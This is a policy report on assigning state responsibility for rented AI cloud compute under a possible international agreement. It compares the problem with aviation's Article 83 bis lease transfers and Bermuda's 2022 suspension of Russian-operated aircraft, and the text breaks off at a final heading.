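# Flag State, State of the Operator and Nuclear Obligation Accounting as Models for Attributing Rented Cloud Compute

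## Which state answers for rented computing power

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house thousands of specialized processors (AI chips), along with the power supply, cooling and networking they need to work together. Companies use the chips to train AI models and to run them for users. Many rent this computing power, or "compute", instead of buying it. A customer sends programs and data over the internet and receives the results the same way, so the customer and the chips can be in different countries, and no hardware crosses a border when the rental begins or ends.

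The parties to any international agreement to limit or monitor large-scale AI computing have to settle how to attribute rented chips: which state reports them, counts them, supervises their use and answers if someone misuses them. Some technical work on such agreements, including *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), leaves questions of sovereignty aside.

### Owner, operator and tenant

In the simplest rental, one company owns the chips, runs the building and sells access by the chip-hour, meaning one AI chip available to one customer (the tenant) for one hour. The tenant decides what runs. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, are tenants that own very little of their hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity.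 At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick) and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that date.

The chain of companies is often longer. The data-center operator, which runs the building and machines and sells access to them, may not own the chips; a joint venture or an investment vehicle may hold part of them. Operators also rent from one another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers. The company that bills the tenant may therefore not be the one that runs the data center. The tenant may also be a subsidiary whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its seat in yet another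 country.

Cross-border rental of this kind is already a diplomatic issue. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had trained a model on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand (华尔街见闻, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). By November Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026), and other Chinese companies were also trying to rent outside China (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). A company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad, a gap that a new US rule addresses (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026).

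### The states with a claim

Up to six states can point to some connection with the same rented chips.

| State | Its link to the chips | What it can do on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | The data center stands on its territory | Inspect the building, license it, cut its power |
| Supplier state | Its export rules govern the chips | Attach conditions to the sale, refuse later shipments |
| Chip owner's state | The company that owns the chips has its seat there | Make the owner disclose its holdings and leases |
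| Data-center operator's state | The company that runs the machines and sells access has its seat there | Demand rental records, order the company to cut off a tenant |
| Tenant's state | The customer that decides what runs has its seat there | License or forbid particular uses, fine the customer |
| Ultimate parent's state | The company at the top of the tenant's chain of ownership has its seat there | Give orders that bind the parent, require accounts for the whole group |

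When an American developer rents Nvidia chips from Microsoft in Virginia, the United States fills all six roles, so no attribution rule is needed. The case Kratsios described involves at least three states: Thailand as host, the United States as supplier, and China as the state of the tenant or, if Moonshot rented through a foreign subsidiary, of the ultimate parent. The parent needs its own row because a tenant can be a shell company. 华尔街见闻 lists using foreign shell companies to hide a customer's real controller among the practices that could bring US penalties even when remote rental itself was lawful.

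### Four tasks

Attribution covers four separate jobs. Reporting means telling the other parties, or a common body, how many chips there are and who can use them. Counting means entering that number against one state's limit. Supervising means continually checking what the tenant runs, with the power to stop it. Answering for a breach means facing the other parties' claims and penalties.

Suppose a Brazilian company rents 30,000 chips in Norway from a French data-center operator. The operator has the best records of who used how many chip-hours, so France is well placed to report. Norway can send an inspector into the building without asking another government. The Brazilian company benefits from the computing, so negotiators worried about how much AI each state can build would probably want the chips counted toward Brazil's total. If the company then trains a model that the agreement forbids,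 the other parties might hold Brazil responsible because it could have prohibited the project, or Norway because it could have cut the power. An agreement can assign reporting, inspection, chip accounting and responsibility for violations to one state, which would be simpler to administer, but any state it picks will lack some of the information or powers needed.

An agreement that ignores rental can leave rented chips uncounted. Suppose its drafters assumed that companies own the chips they use and keep them in their home country, and so required each party to declare the chips that its companies own on its territory. Norway leaves out the 30,000 chips because a French company owns them. France leaves them out because they are in Norway, and Brazil has none to declare because its company owns no chips. All three governments have followed the text, but none of the chips are in the register.

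The opposite mistake is to let every state with a link to the chips declare them. If Norway declares 30,000 chips as the host state, France declares the same chips as the operator's state, and Brazil declares them as the tenant's state, the register shows 90,000. All three states have then used up part of their limits on the same machines, and inspectors who compare the register with chip sales cannot tell a duplicate entry from an error or a false declaration.

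Existing statistics can mislead in both ways. Epoch AI assigns rented compute to the cloud company in its data on owners, and to the developer in its data on users. Each dataset is sound for its purpose, but anyone who added OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents to the totals of the cloud companies it rents from would count most of them twice. Nvidia's sales figures use a third basis, the customer's billing location. Customers billed in Singapore brought in about 22% of the company's revenue, but more than 99% of the equipment billed there went to data centers elsewhere, according to 华尔街见闻.

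Short rentals complicate the count further. If the Brazilian company keeps its 30,000 chips for ten days, it uses 7.2 million chip-hours (30,000 × 24 × 10). A register that parties update every few months may list the chips under whichever tenant is renting them on the day of the update, and so miss the Brazilian company entirely.

If each host state must declare every chip on its soil, each chip appears once, provided that every host is a party. But a state that has reached its limit at home can still rent more compute abroad without changing its own account. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes draft treaty text that requires each party to declare the chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" and update the register every 90 days. That wording could cover clusters outside a party's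 territory, because jurisdiction in international law can reach beyond a state's borders.

### Territory and nationality

Governments that claim authority over a data center rely mainly on two principles. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies both principles to computing and calls the operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", meaning that it gives the operator's home government a legal basis for claims about machines in another country. The United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

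The host state relies on territory, while the states of the chip owner, the data-center operator, the tenant and the ultimate parent rely on nationality. The supplier state's position is more difficult because it has clear authority over the chips as they leave its territory but must then find a way to keep that authority.

A state can often make rules for conduct abroad, but its power to enforce them there is more limited, because its officials may not perform their functions on another state's territory without that state's consent. A 2006 survey by the secretariat of the United Nations International Law Commission, a body of jurists that helps to codify international law, separates the authority to make rules, to judge cases under them and to secure compliance. The survey starts from the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state needs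 a permissive rule of international law before it exercises its power on foreign soil. The Court distinguished this from acting at home on events that happened elsewhere.

So Brazil could forbid its company to train a certain kind of model anywhere in the world, and could fine it in São Paulo if it disobeyed. It could not send inspectors to the Norwegian data center without Norway's consent. Norway can enter the building, but the tenant may have no office, staff or bank account in the country, and inspecting the racks may not reveal what is running on them. An agreement that gives supervision to the tenant's state would need the host state's advance consent or its help.

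### How often host and operator states differ

Richardson and colleagues measured one part of this overlap. They searched public sources on 193 countries and found 775 data center projects in 123 of them, all outside the United States. These projects represent about $360 billion in existing and planned investment. For each project they recorded the host country and, where they could find it, the operator's nationality. They used reported investment as a proxy for computing capacity, which few projects disclose.

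| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company, outside China | 6% | 1% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% |
| Chinese company, inside China | 2% | 4% |
| Domestic company in other countries | 10% | 11% |
| No operator found | 53% | 36% |

The row for Chinese companies inside China is the difference between two published figures, and the first column adds up to 101% because of rounding. Foreign companies therefore operate about 36% of the projects by number and 49% by value. The paper gives about 53% by value, which appears to include Chinese companies inside China. Among projects that reported an AI use, US companies operated 27% by number and 56% by value.

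Foreign companies run about half of the value if every missing operator is domestic, and 85% if every one is foreign. The true share may be in the lower part of that range, because the researchers began with a list of 26 well-known operators, 22 of them American or Chinese, and small local companies were probably easier to miss. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024 and include projects that nobody had yet built. Still, the general finding that operator and host often belong to different states, especially in expensive projects, seems robust.

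The review also shows roughly how much the choice of principle matters. Richardson and colleagues take an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States and add the 48% of the remainder that US companies operate, for a total of about 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76). A purely territorial rule would therefore attribute 54% of world capacity to the United States, while a rule that also counted foreign sites with American operators would attribute 76%. The second figure is rough because it assumes that the sample represents all capacity abroad, but a gap of 22 percentage points would matter in any negotiation over limits. Neither figure accounts for tenants, whose nationality the review did not record.

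### The treaty's accounts and the law of state responsibility

International lawyers use "attribution" more narrowly, to mean treating someone's conduct as the act of a state. The International Law Commission's (2001) articles on the subject are not a treaty, though the UN General Assembly took note of them that December. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as ministries, courts and provincial governments. Under Article 8, the conduct of private persons counts as the state's act only if they in fact carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

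An ordinary company that rents chips for its own business meets neither test, whatever its nationality, and state funding alone is unlikely to change that. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own part in the conflict. But it declined to treat the acts of the contras, an armed group that depended heavily on American support, as American acts in general, because the evidence did not show enough control over them. In the later *Tadić* case, a tribunal accepted a looser test of "overall control" for armed groups, though on a different legal question. Under either standard, a state subsidy to an AI developer would not make its training runs acts of state, but a ministry's order to carry out a particular run would make that run one.

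An entry in a treaty's accounts therefore does not by itself make a state answerable. If the 30,000 chips are counted on Brazil's account and the tenant trains a forbidden model, Brazil may not have broken any promise. The drafters can change this in two ways. They can oblige each party to supervise the compute attributed to it, which makes a state responsible for failing to supervise, much as a government is responsible for failing to protect a foreign embassy from a private mob. Or they can write a guarantee, under which the state answers for the result however careful it was. States would find the guarantee harder to accept, particularly for machines in a country where their officials have no right of entry. Proof is also a problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists among its open questions how to tell whether the cloud provider or the user is to blame for a violation,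 and whether a government was behind it.

### Three older regimes

Governments have already divided these tasks for other assets that operate outside their home country. In civil aviation, an aircraft has the nationality of its State of Registry, which oversees its safety. That state can agree to transfer much of this work to the State of the Operator, where the company that flies the aircraft has its principal place of business. In shipping, a ship has the nationality of its flag state, whose law governs it at sea. Owners may choose a flag state with which they have little other connection. In nuclear trade, a supplier state attaches treaty conditions, known as obligations, to a quantity of material. Those conditions stay with the material in the accounts wherever it goes, even after a plant has mixed it with material from other suppliers.

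## Leased aircraft: how Article 83 bis moves oversight to the operator's state

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948), signed in Chicago in December 1944 and usually called the Chicago Convention, is the basic treaty of civil aviation. Under Article 17, an aircraft has the nationality of the state in which it is registered, called the State of Registry. Article 18 lets an aircraft change registers but does not allow it to be validly registered in two states at once. Aircraft on international flights also bear nationality and registration marks, so an inspector at any airport can tell which state to contact.

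The State of Registry is responsible for most of the safety work. It certifies that the aircraft is fit to fly, licenses the crew and the radio, and must ensure that the aircraft follows local flight rules wherever it goes. Other states must accept its certificates if they meet the minimum standards that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes as numbered annexes to the convention. The State of Registry must also tell any other party to the convention, on demand, who owns a particular aircraft, and send ICAO reports on the ownership and control of aircraft that habitually fly abroad.

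A state that the aircraft visits is sovereign over its own airspace. Its officials may search the aircraft on landing or departure and inspect its documents, and it holds the inquiry if the aircraft crashes there. But the State of Registry issues the certificates those officials inspect, and is also supposed to supervise the maintenance and training the certificates depend on.

None of this changes when a foreign airline flies the aircraft. If an airline in Chile leases an Australian-registered plane and flies it around South America for six years, Australia keeps all its duties, even if the plane never lands there.

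### Why leasing split oversight

Such cases were rare in 1944. Von Erlach (1990), in *Public Law Aspects of Lease, Charter and Interchange of Aircraft*, dates the rapid growth of leasing from the mid-1960s. Leasing let airlines fly the latest aircraft without paying the full price, and some forms of financing brought tax advantages. Guinness Peat Aviation, one of the two main leasing companies, owned about 20 aircraft in 1983 and 165 by early 1989. That year it ordered 308 more, then the largest order in the history of civil aircraft manufacturing. With earlier orders, this would have brought its fleet to about 820, larger than any Western airline's.

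ICAO's *Aircraft Lease Arrangements for Commercial Air Transport* distinguishes three arrangements. In a dry lease, the airline takes the aircraft without a crew and is fully responsible for operating it, much like a company that charters a ship bareboat. In a wet lease, the aircraft comes with crew, maintenance and insurance. The lessor still controls the flying, roughly as a cloud company still runs the machines it rents out. An interchange combines elements of both, with different airlines operating the same aircraft.

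Oversight is split between states mainly in dry leases. The State of the Operator, the airline's home state, issues its operator certificate (its license to run commercial flights) and must keep continuous control over how it operates. The State of Registry remains responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness and the crew's licenses. Two authorities supervise the same flight under rules that may conflict, and the State of Registry may have no inspectors on the same continent as the aircraft. Learmount reported in *Flight International* that James Busey of the US Federal Aviation Administration worried in 1990 about aircraft owned by a company in one country, operated by an airline in a second, maintained by someone else and possibly flown by crews from a fourth.

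The two companies could avoid the split by moving the aircraft to the airline's home register. But a lessor may prefer a register that makes it easier to recover the aircraft if the airline stops paying, and re-registration takes time at the start and end of the lease.

Governments needed almost twenty years to agree on another remedy. A diplomatic conference in Guadalajara asked ICAO to study the problem in 1961. Von Erlach recounts that an ICAO subcommittee considered amending the convention but did not think the problem important enough to justify such a slow procedure. By 1974 ICAO's governing Council had instead attached a note to three annexes, urging any State of Registry that could not do its work adequately to delegate it to the State of the Operator. The note did not change any state's duties under the convention, so a State of Registry that delegated its inspections remained responsible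 for them, and a third country where the aircraft landed did not have to accept the arrangement.

The United Kingdom, the United States and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, had been pressing for an amendment since the early 1970s. ICAO's Assembly adopted one in October 1980 with no votes against. It became Article 83 bis. "Bis" is the usual label for an article inserted after an existing one.

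### What the two states can transfer

ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1980) allows two states to agree to transfer public duties for an aircraft from one to the other. The aircraft must be on the first state's register and flown under a lease, charter, interchange or similar arrangement by an operator whose principal place of business is in the second. If the operator has no such place of business, its permanent residence counts. The lessor and the airline cannot transfer any of these duties through their lease, and a country that the aircraft merely visits cannot take them over.

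The agreement may transfer "all or part" of the State of Registry's functions under four provisions of the convention.

| Provision | What the State of Registry must do | What the State of the Operator can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Make sure that aircraft with its marks obey the flight rules in force wherever they are, and prosecute violations | Enforcing those rules for the leased aircraft |
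| Article 30 | License the radio equipment and the crew members who use it | Radio station and radio operator licenses |
| Article 31 | Issue or validate the certificate of airworthiness | The certificate, and continuing checks on maintenance, equipment and logs |
| Article 32(a) | Issue or validate the licenses of pilots and other operating crew | Licenses, ratings and medical requirements |

Article 12 requires every state to enforce flight rules on all aircraft over its own territory, and to ensure that aircraft carrying its marks follow the flight rules in force elsewhere. Article 83 bis can transfer only the second duty to the operator's state, because the first does not depend on registration. Over the high seas, ICAO sets the rules under the convention.

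Article 31 covers the most oversight work. *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements* (Vaugeois, 2026), a presentation by an ICAO legal officer, matches each provision to the annexes that detail it. Under Article 31 alone, the two states can divide responsibility for the airworthiness certificate, performance limits, instruments, communication and navigation equipment, maintenance, manuals and records, moving some items and leaving others.

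Article 32(a) makes the biggest practical difference to an airline. Without a transfer, every Chilean pilot who flies the Australian-registered plane abroad needs either a license that Australia has issued or a foreign license that Australia has formally accepted ("rendered valid"). After a transfer, Chile can issue or validate the licenses for its own airline's crews.

Article 83 bis transfers nothing outside these four provisions. The aircraft keeps its nationality and marks, and the State of Registry must still report who owns it. If the aircraft crashes abroad, the State of Registry can still send observers to the inquiry under Article 26. The 1964 subcommittee had also considered Article 26, but the Assembly did not include it. Article 83 bis therefore moves supervision but leaves most of the reporting with the State of Registry. It does not address counting, because the convention does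 not limit how many aircraft a state may register.

### When the transfer takes effect

States transfer duties under Article 83 bis by signing a specific agreement, not merely by ratifying the protocol. ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015), a working paper for its Legal Committee, calls the article an umbrella provision, meaning that it gives states the option to make such agreements. Any function that the agreement does not clearly reassign remains with the State of Registry. This default is useful because a state remains responsible for each duty even if the agreement is badly drafted, although that state may believe it has given the duty away.

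Article 83 bis relieves the State of Registry of responsibility for any duty it transfers. ICAO's lawyers call this "transfer not delegation", a phrase Turcot also uses in *Using ICAO's Enhanced Tools for the Implementation of Article 83 bis*. If Chile takes over crew licensing from Australia and then licenses incompetent pilots, other governments have to complain to Chile. Under the older practice of delegation, they could have held Australia responsible for a licensing office it did not run. This relief also makes the arrangement more attractive to the State of Registry, which would otherwise give up control of the work but remain responsible for it.

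In practice, the State of Registry is relieved of less responsibility than the wording suggests. Vaugeois lists monitoring the other state's safety oversight among its continuing responsibilities. This duty is compatible with the relief if the State of Registry is not responsible for each failure in the transferred work but must respond when it learns that the other authority cannot carry out that work. Article 83 bis has no rule on this, so much depends on the two governments' agreement.

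The agreement binds a third state only once the two governments have registered it with ICAO's Council and it has become public, or one of them has directly told the third state's authorities that it exists and what it covers. Until then, Peru could treat Australia as responsible for the plane and object to a crew member's Chilean license. Article 33 of the convention would support that objection, because it obliges states to recognize licenses from the State of Registry and does not mention the State of the Operator.

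The third state must also have ratified the protocol, because it is in force only for states that have done so. Of ICAO's 193 member states, 182 were parties by February 2026, according to Vaugeois. For the rest, ICAO publishes letters in its *Article 83 bis Repository* from governments explaining how they treat these aircraft over their territory.

### The register and the paper on board

ICAO's agreement summary is a short document that lets inspectors quickly find out which state is responsible for what. It lists the two states and their contact points, gives the agreement's dates, shows for each provision and annex whether responsibility has moved, and identifies the aircraft by type, registration marks and serial number. Annex 6 requires an aeroplane under an Article 83 bis agreement to carry a certified copy of the summary.

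The summary helps in ramp inspections, in which local officials examine a foreign aircraft while it is parked at their airport. An inspector in Lima sees an aircraft with Australian marks and a crew with Chilean licenses. Without the summary, this looks like a breach of Article 32(a). The summary shows that Australia has transferred crew licensing to Chile, so Chile is the authority to call about a problem with a pilot. It may also show that airworthiness stayed with Australia, in which case a question about the certificate of airworthiness goes to Canberra. ICAO expects third states to train inspectors for such cases and to adapt their own laws so that a valid transfer does not count as an offense.

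The inspector can also look the aircraft up on ICAO's public website for aeronautical agreements. According to ICAO's *WAGMAR User Guide*, an official of one state enters the parties and dates, uploads the full agreement, selects the functions being transferred and lists each aircraft. The entry stays pending until the other state approves or rejects it, and only an approved agreement gets a registration number. Anyone can then search by serial number or registration mark and download the summary for a single aircraft.

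Later changes go through a similar check. If one state adds an aircraft to an approved agreement or deletes one, the system marks the entry as modified until the other state approves the change. The state making the change can avoid this wait by ticking a box to confirm that the other has already agreed, which returns the entry to approved at once. However, a mistaken confirmation could leave the register wrong.

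ICAO does not review the substance of the states' agreements and, according to its 2015 paper, has no legal authority to do so. Registration proves that two governments say they have divided the work in a certain way and gives other governments notice of this, but it is not evidence that either government can do its share.

### Many ratifications, few agreements

The protocol needed 98 ratifications, two thirds of ICAO's membership in 1980. ICAO's list of parties shows Oman as the first, in March 1981. The protocol did not enter into force until June 20, 1997, when Moldova deposited its ratification. Von Erlach, writing in 1990, found nothing controversial in the article that would explain the delay. The number of parties reached 166 in October 2015.

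States have ratified the article much more readily than they have used it. By late October 2015, ICAO had registered 365 Article 83 bis agreements, about 20 a year since the protocol took effect. The total rose to 412 by the end of 2016, according to ICAO's *Manual on the implementation of Article 83 bis* (2017), which still called this relatively few given how much leasing had grown. ICAO's website held more than 5,500 registrations in February 2026, but that figure does not show whether transfers have become more common. It includes ordinary air transport agreements, and ICAO had already registered 5,627 agreements of both kinds by October 2015.

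These totals also do not show how many aircraft are involved. An agreement can cover one aircraft or an airline's whole leased fleet, and the states can add aircraft later without signing a new agreement.

According to the manual, ICAO's safety audits found that many agreements did not meet the requirements of Article 83 bis, and that most parties had not changed their national rules to allow for transfers. An aviation authority normally applies its licensing and airworthiness rules to aircraft on its own register, so it needs a legal basis to apply them to an aircraft on another state's register, or to stop applying them to one on its own.

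Australia's Civil Aviation Act has such a provision. Australian rules can apply to a foreign aircraft, or cease to apply to an Australian one, to the extent that an Article 83 bis agreement has moved the function. Malaysia ratified the protocol in July 2003 but still cannot use the article because it lacks some of the necessary legislation. Its civil aviation authority, CAAM, announced in *Article 83 bis Agreement* (2026) that it would sign no agreements until the amendments were in place.

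### Why the task force favored long dry leases

ICAO had looked into the low uptake before. A working group of its Legal Committee found no legal problem with the wording of Article 83 bis, but concluded that some states did not understand how it applied or how leasing worked. ICAO then set up a task force in September 2014, with experts from three international organizations and 12 states, including Ireland, the United States and Russia. It met in Montreal, Dublin and Bermuda over the following year.

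ICAO's 2015 paper reports that the task force recommended the article mostly for long-term dry leases, while accepting that wet leases, charters and interchanges could qualify in theory. In a wet lease, the lessor supplies the crew and controls the flights, and the lessor's aviation authority usually supervises both already. If the aircraft is also registered in that country, the customer's state has little to take over. In a dry lease, the customer's state already supervises the pilots' employer, the flight operations and often the main maintenance base, so moving the remaining duties there brings most of the oversight together.

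Transferring oversight is hardly worthwhile for an aircraft that an airline needs for a few weeks, because the two governments have to compare their laws, assess each other's authorities, negotiate the division of duties and notify everyone else. The task force made an exception for short leases that recur, such as one that an airline takes every summer, for which the governments can do most of the work once and reuse it.

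It also made five recommendations. Two concerned the online register, which ICAO's rules did not yet provide for, and a third concerned the requirement to carry a summary on board. The fourth asked ICAO to clarify who counts as the operator in general aviation (roughly, private and business flying) and whether the article could apply to drones and to work such as crop spraying. The fifth urged the remaining states to ratify the article and adapt their laws, and until then not to bar these aircraft from their airspace merely because they had not done so. ICAO has since built the register and made the summary compulsory.

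### One airliner from signature to return

Suppose the Chilean airline takes the Australian-registered plane, an Airbus A320, on a six-year dry lease. Both countries are parties to the protocol. *(OPS.27) Article 83 bis agreement* (2024), guidance from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), sets out the procedure and includes a model agreement.

The two authorities start by assessing each other. Australia needs to know whether Chilean law allows Chile to supervise a foreign-registered aircraft, and whether Chile's authority has enough trained inspectors who know the A320. Chile has to decide whether to take on the work. ICAO advises both states to repeat the assessment during the lease, because an authority that was competent when the agreement was signed may lose staff or fall behind.

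The heads of the two authorities then sign the formal agreement. CASA requires five further steps: an exchange of letters in which Australia asks Chile to take on specified duties and Chile agrees, a detailed agreement on how the transfer will work, another on airworthiness, registration with ICAO, and a notice in Australia's official gazette. One schedule identifies the A320 by type, registration mark and serial number, so a second aircraft added a year later would need its own entry.

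CASA's model for commercial airliners transfers only some of the duties that Article 83 bis allows. Chile would take over enforcement of the rules of the air, crew licensing, and the State of Registry's duties for flight operations. Australia would keep Annex 8, which covers airworthiness. The only airworthiness task to move would be approving line stations, the places away from the airline's main base where mechanics service the plane between flights. A second schedule divides the tasks on which the annexes overlap. So even in a long dry lease, a cautious State of Registry can keep oversight of the aircraft's condition while the other state supervises the crew.

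Chile informs other governments directly, and its authority ensures that the plane carries certified copies of the agreement and the airline's operator certificate. Chilean inspectors then do the routine work. At first, officials from both countries meet every six months to review inspection findings, maintenance and any problems with the airline's procedures. CASA keeps the right to do its own inspections or audits after reasonable notice and to see Chile's files on the airline. These rights come from the agreement between the two countries, not from Article 83 bis, so a State of Registry that does not negotiate them may find it hard to check whether the other state is doing its job.

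In the third year, the airline may want to sublease the A320 to a company in Argentina. Under CASA's model, the Chilean authority has to tell CASA first. ICAO's guidance also requires Australia, as the State of Registry, to agree before Chile delegates its new duties any further. If the Argentine company becomes the operator, Chile is no longer the State of the Operator, and Australia would have to make a new agreement with Argentina or resume the duties itself.

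When the lease ends, the transferred duties go back to Australia. CASA publishes another gazette notice, and the two states remove the plane from their entry in ICAO's register. Chilean licenses alone are then no longer enough, so the crew that flies the plane home needs licenses that Australia has issued or validated. An orderly return requires the airline to hand over the plane and the two authorities to exchange its records. In a dispute, a State of Registry that has kept responsibility for airworthiness can suspend an aircraft's certificate but may be unable to reach the aircraft. This happened in March 2022, when Bermuda provisionally suspended the airworthiness certificates of the aircraft operating under its agreement with Russia.

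## Bermuda's aircraft in Russia, 2022

In early 2022 Bermuda, a British Overseas Territory, had more than 900 aircraft on its register, and about 30 Russian airlines were flying more than 700 of them. FlightGlobal reported that several of the largest airlines, including Aeroflot and S7, had almost entirely Bermuda-registered fleets. Many of the planes were Airbus and Boeing models leased from foreign companies. Bermuda's regulator advertised competitive fees, inspectors around the world and possible tax advantages, but Utair, a large carrier, had been moving its Boeing 737s to the Russian register to save money on overseas airworthiness administration.

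### Which duties lay where

Under its Article 83 bis agreement with Russia, Bermuda had transferred responsibility for crew licensing and the rules of the air and kept responsibility for airworthiness, much as Australia's model agreement proposes. Russia also certified the airlines, as the State of the Operator always does.

| Duty | Under the agreement | After Russia suspended it |
|---|---|---|
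| Certifying the aircraft and checking their maintenance | Bermuda | Bermuda |
| Licensing the crews | Russia | Bermuda |
| Making sure the aircraft obey flight rules abroad | Russia | Bermuda |
| Certifying the airlines | Russia | Russia |
| Keeping the register | Bermuda | Bermuda |

A Russian crew could therefore fly a Bermuda-registered Airbus with Russian licenses, but only as long as Bermuda was willing to certify the plane.

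### How sanctions ended the certificates

The sanctions that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24 took away most of what Bermuda needed to oversee the airworthiness of its registered aircraft in Russia. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority gave the reasons in a notice, *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness, of Those Bermuda Registered Aircraft* (2022). European Union rules restricted the authority's inspections and audits, and the British government advised that Russia was not safe for Bermuda's inspectors to enter. Airbus and Boeing could no longer send Russian airlines the technical data needed to keep their planes airworthy. Suppliers could not sell the airlines parts, and EU maintenance companies that Bermuda had approved could do only limited work on the fleet.

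The sanctions also required lessors to end their Russian leases, and the EU set a deadline of March 28. When a lease ended, the approved arrangements for maintaining the aircraft ended too, and its certificate lapsed. The regulator knew that airlines were still flying some of these planes.

Bermuda had suspended some certificates as early as March 2. On March 7 it warned airlines, lessors and other regulators that it might soon take wider action, and on March 11 it decided to suspend the certificates of every aircraft covered by the agreement. The suspension took effect at 23:59 UTC on March 12, or on landing for any plane then in the air. Bermuda's law required it to be satisfied that each aircraft met the airworthiness rules, and it no longer had any way of knowing whether they did. It did not say that it had found defects in the fleet.

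Russia responded by suspending the agreement. Bermuda's regulator told FlightGlobal that this had "no meaningful impact" because the planes were already grounded. However, the duties that Russia had taken over went back to Bermuda as the State of Registry, so a Russian license was no longer valid on a Bermuda-registered aircraft. Bermuda's agreements with Azerbaijan and Tajikistan stayed in force, according to the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *Status of Bermuda Registered Aircraft Not Operated by Russian Air Operators* (2022).

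Bermuda now held all the duties of a State of Registry but could perform even fewer of them than before. New sanctions law that took effect in the territory on April 14 required the regulator to withdraw its technical support for maintenance and other airworthiness work in Russia (Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority, 2022).

### The second registration

Russia had begun to move the aircraft to its own register before Bermuda grounded them. On March 7 ICAO's Council heard that Russia had asked its airlines to register leased planes in Russia that were already on foreign registers. On March 10 Russia banned the export of aircraft. From March 23, Decree 411 allowed airlines to register planes leased from companies in countries Russia considered "unfriendly", without evidence that the foreign register had removed them. A separate resolution let the airlines keep the planes and insure them under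 Russian rules.

Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament on March 22 that Russia had transferred almost 800 aircraft to its own register. He said that the lessors had refused to sell their planes and insisted on getting them back, and that returning them would leave Russia without aviation. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) reproduces these remarks as part of the evidence that 19 Council members submitted. According to the same evidence, Irish lessors owned 515 planes in Russia, worth about $10 billion. That figure counts leased planes, while Bermuda's figure of more than 700 covers every aircraft on its register that a Russian airline flew.

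Bermuda and Ireland kept the planes on their registers and said they would remove them only at the owner's request and after the discharge of any registered mortgage. One Boeing 777 was therefore registered as EI-UNL in Ireland and RA73279 in Russia. Its serial number, 28515, was the same under both registrations, which made the duplicate easy to identify. The Bermudian and Irish authorities published lists of the affected aircraft so that other governments could check.

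Article 18 of the Chicago Convention prohibits double registration but does not specify which of two registrations is valid. Article 19 leaves registration to national law, which on its own would let Russia rely on its decree. The Council read the two articles together to mean that once a plane is on one state's register, another state can register it only through a valid transfer under the applicable law. On this reading, the Russian registrations were invalid from the start.

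### ICAO's response

On March 18 ICAO opened a secure website listing aircraft that Russian airlines might be flying abroad with suspended certificates, and wrote to remind all member states of their duty to check foreign operators. Ten days later it asked how Russia checked that other states had removed aircraft from their registers before adding them to its own. Russia did not supply evidence of removal. On June 15 ICAO declared a "significant safety concern", a formal warning to other states about a country's safety oversight.

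A week later the Council decided by majority that Russia had violated Articles 18 and 19 by registering the planes a second time, and Articles 29 and 31 by letting them fly without valid certificates. It also found that Russia had violated Ukraine's airspace. That autumn the Assembly endorsed these findings and urged Russia to resolve the status of the leased aircraft, in a resolution that ICAO circulated as *Resolution Adopted at the 41st Session of the Assembly* (2023). ICAO could do little more because, as The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) notes, it has no policing powers.

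The Assembly returned to the question at its next session, in September and October 2025. The Council reported in ICAO's *Infractions à la Convention relative à l'aviation civile internationale* (2025) that it had heard nothing from Russia about any remedy since the resolution. Russia asked the Assembly to rescind the resolution. It argued in *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) that the safety concern was political, that ICAO had imposed it without a visit, and that the warning cast doubt on thousands of aircraft that had only ever been on the Russian register. It also cited a declaration by 18 governments, including Russia's, that called the "so-called 'dual' registration" a direct result of sanctions.

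Most delegations that spoke sided with the Council, according to ICAO's *Executive Committee Report* (2025). When one delegation challenged the chair's conclusion that the 2022 resolution should stay in force, a large majority upheld the conclusion by show of hands. The full Assembly approved the committee's report on October 3, according to ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026). Russia also failed to win support for its paper against the sanctions and did not regain its seat on the Council.

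### Who paid for the aircraft

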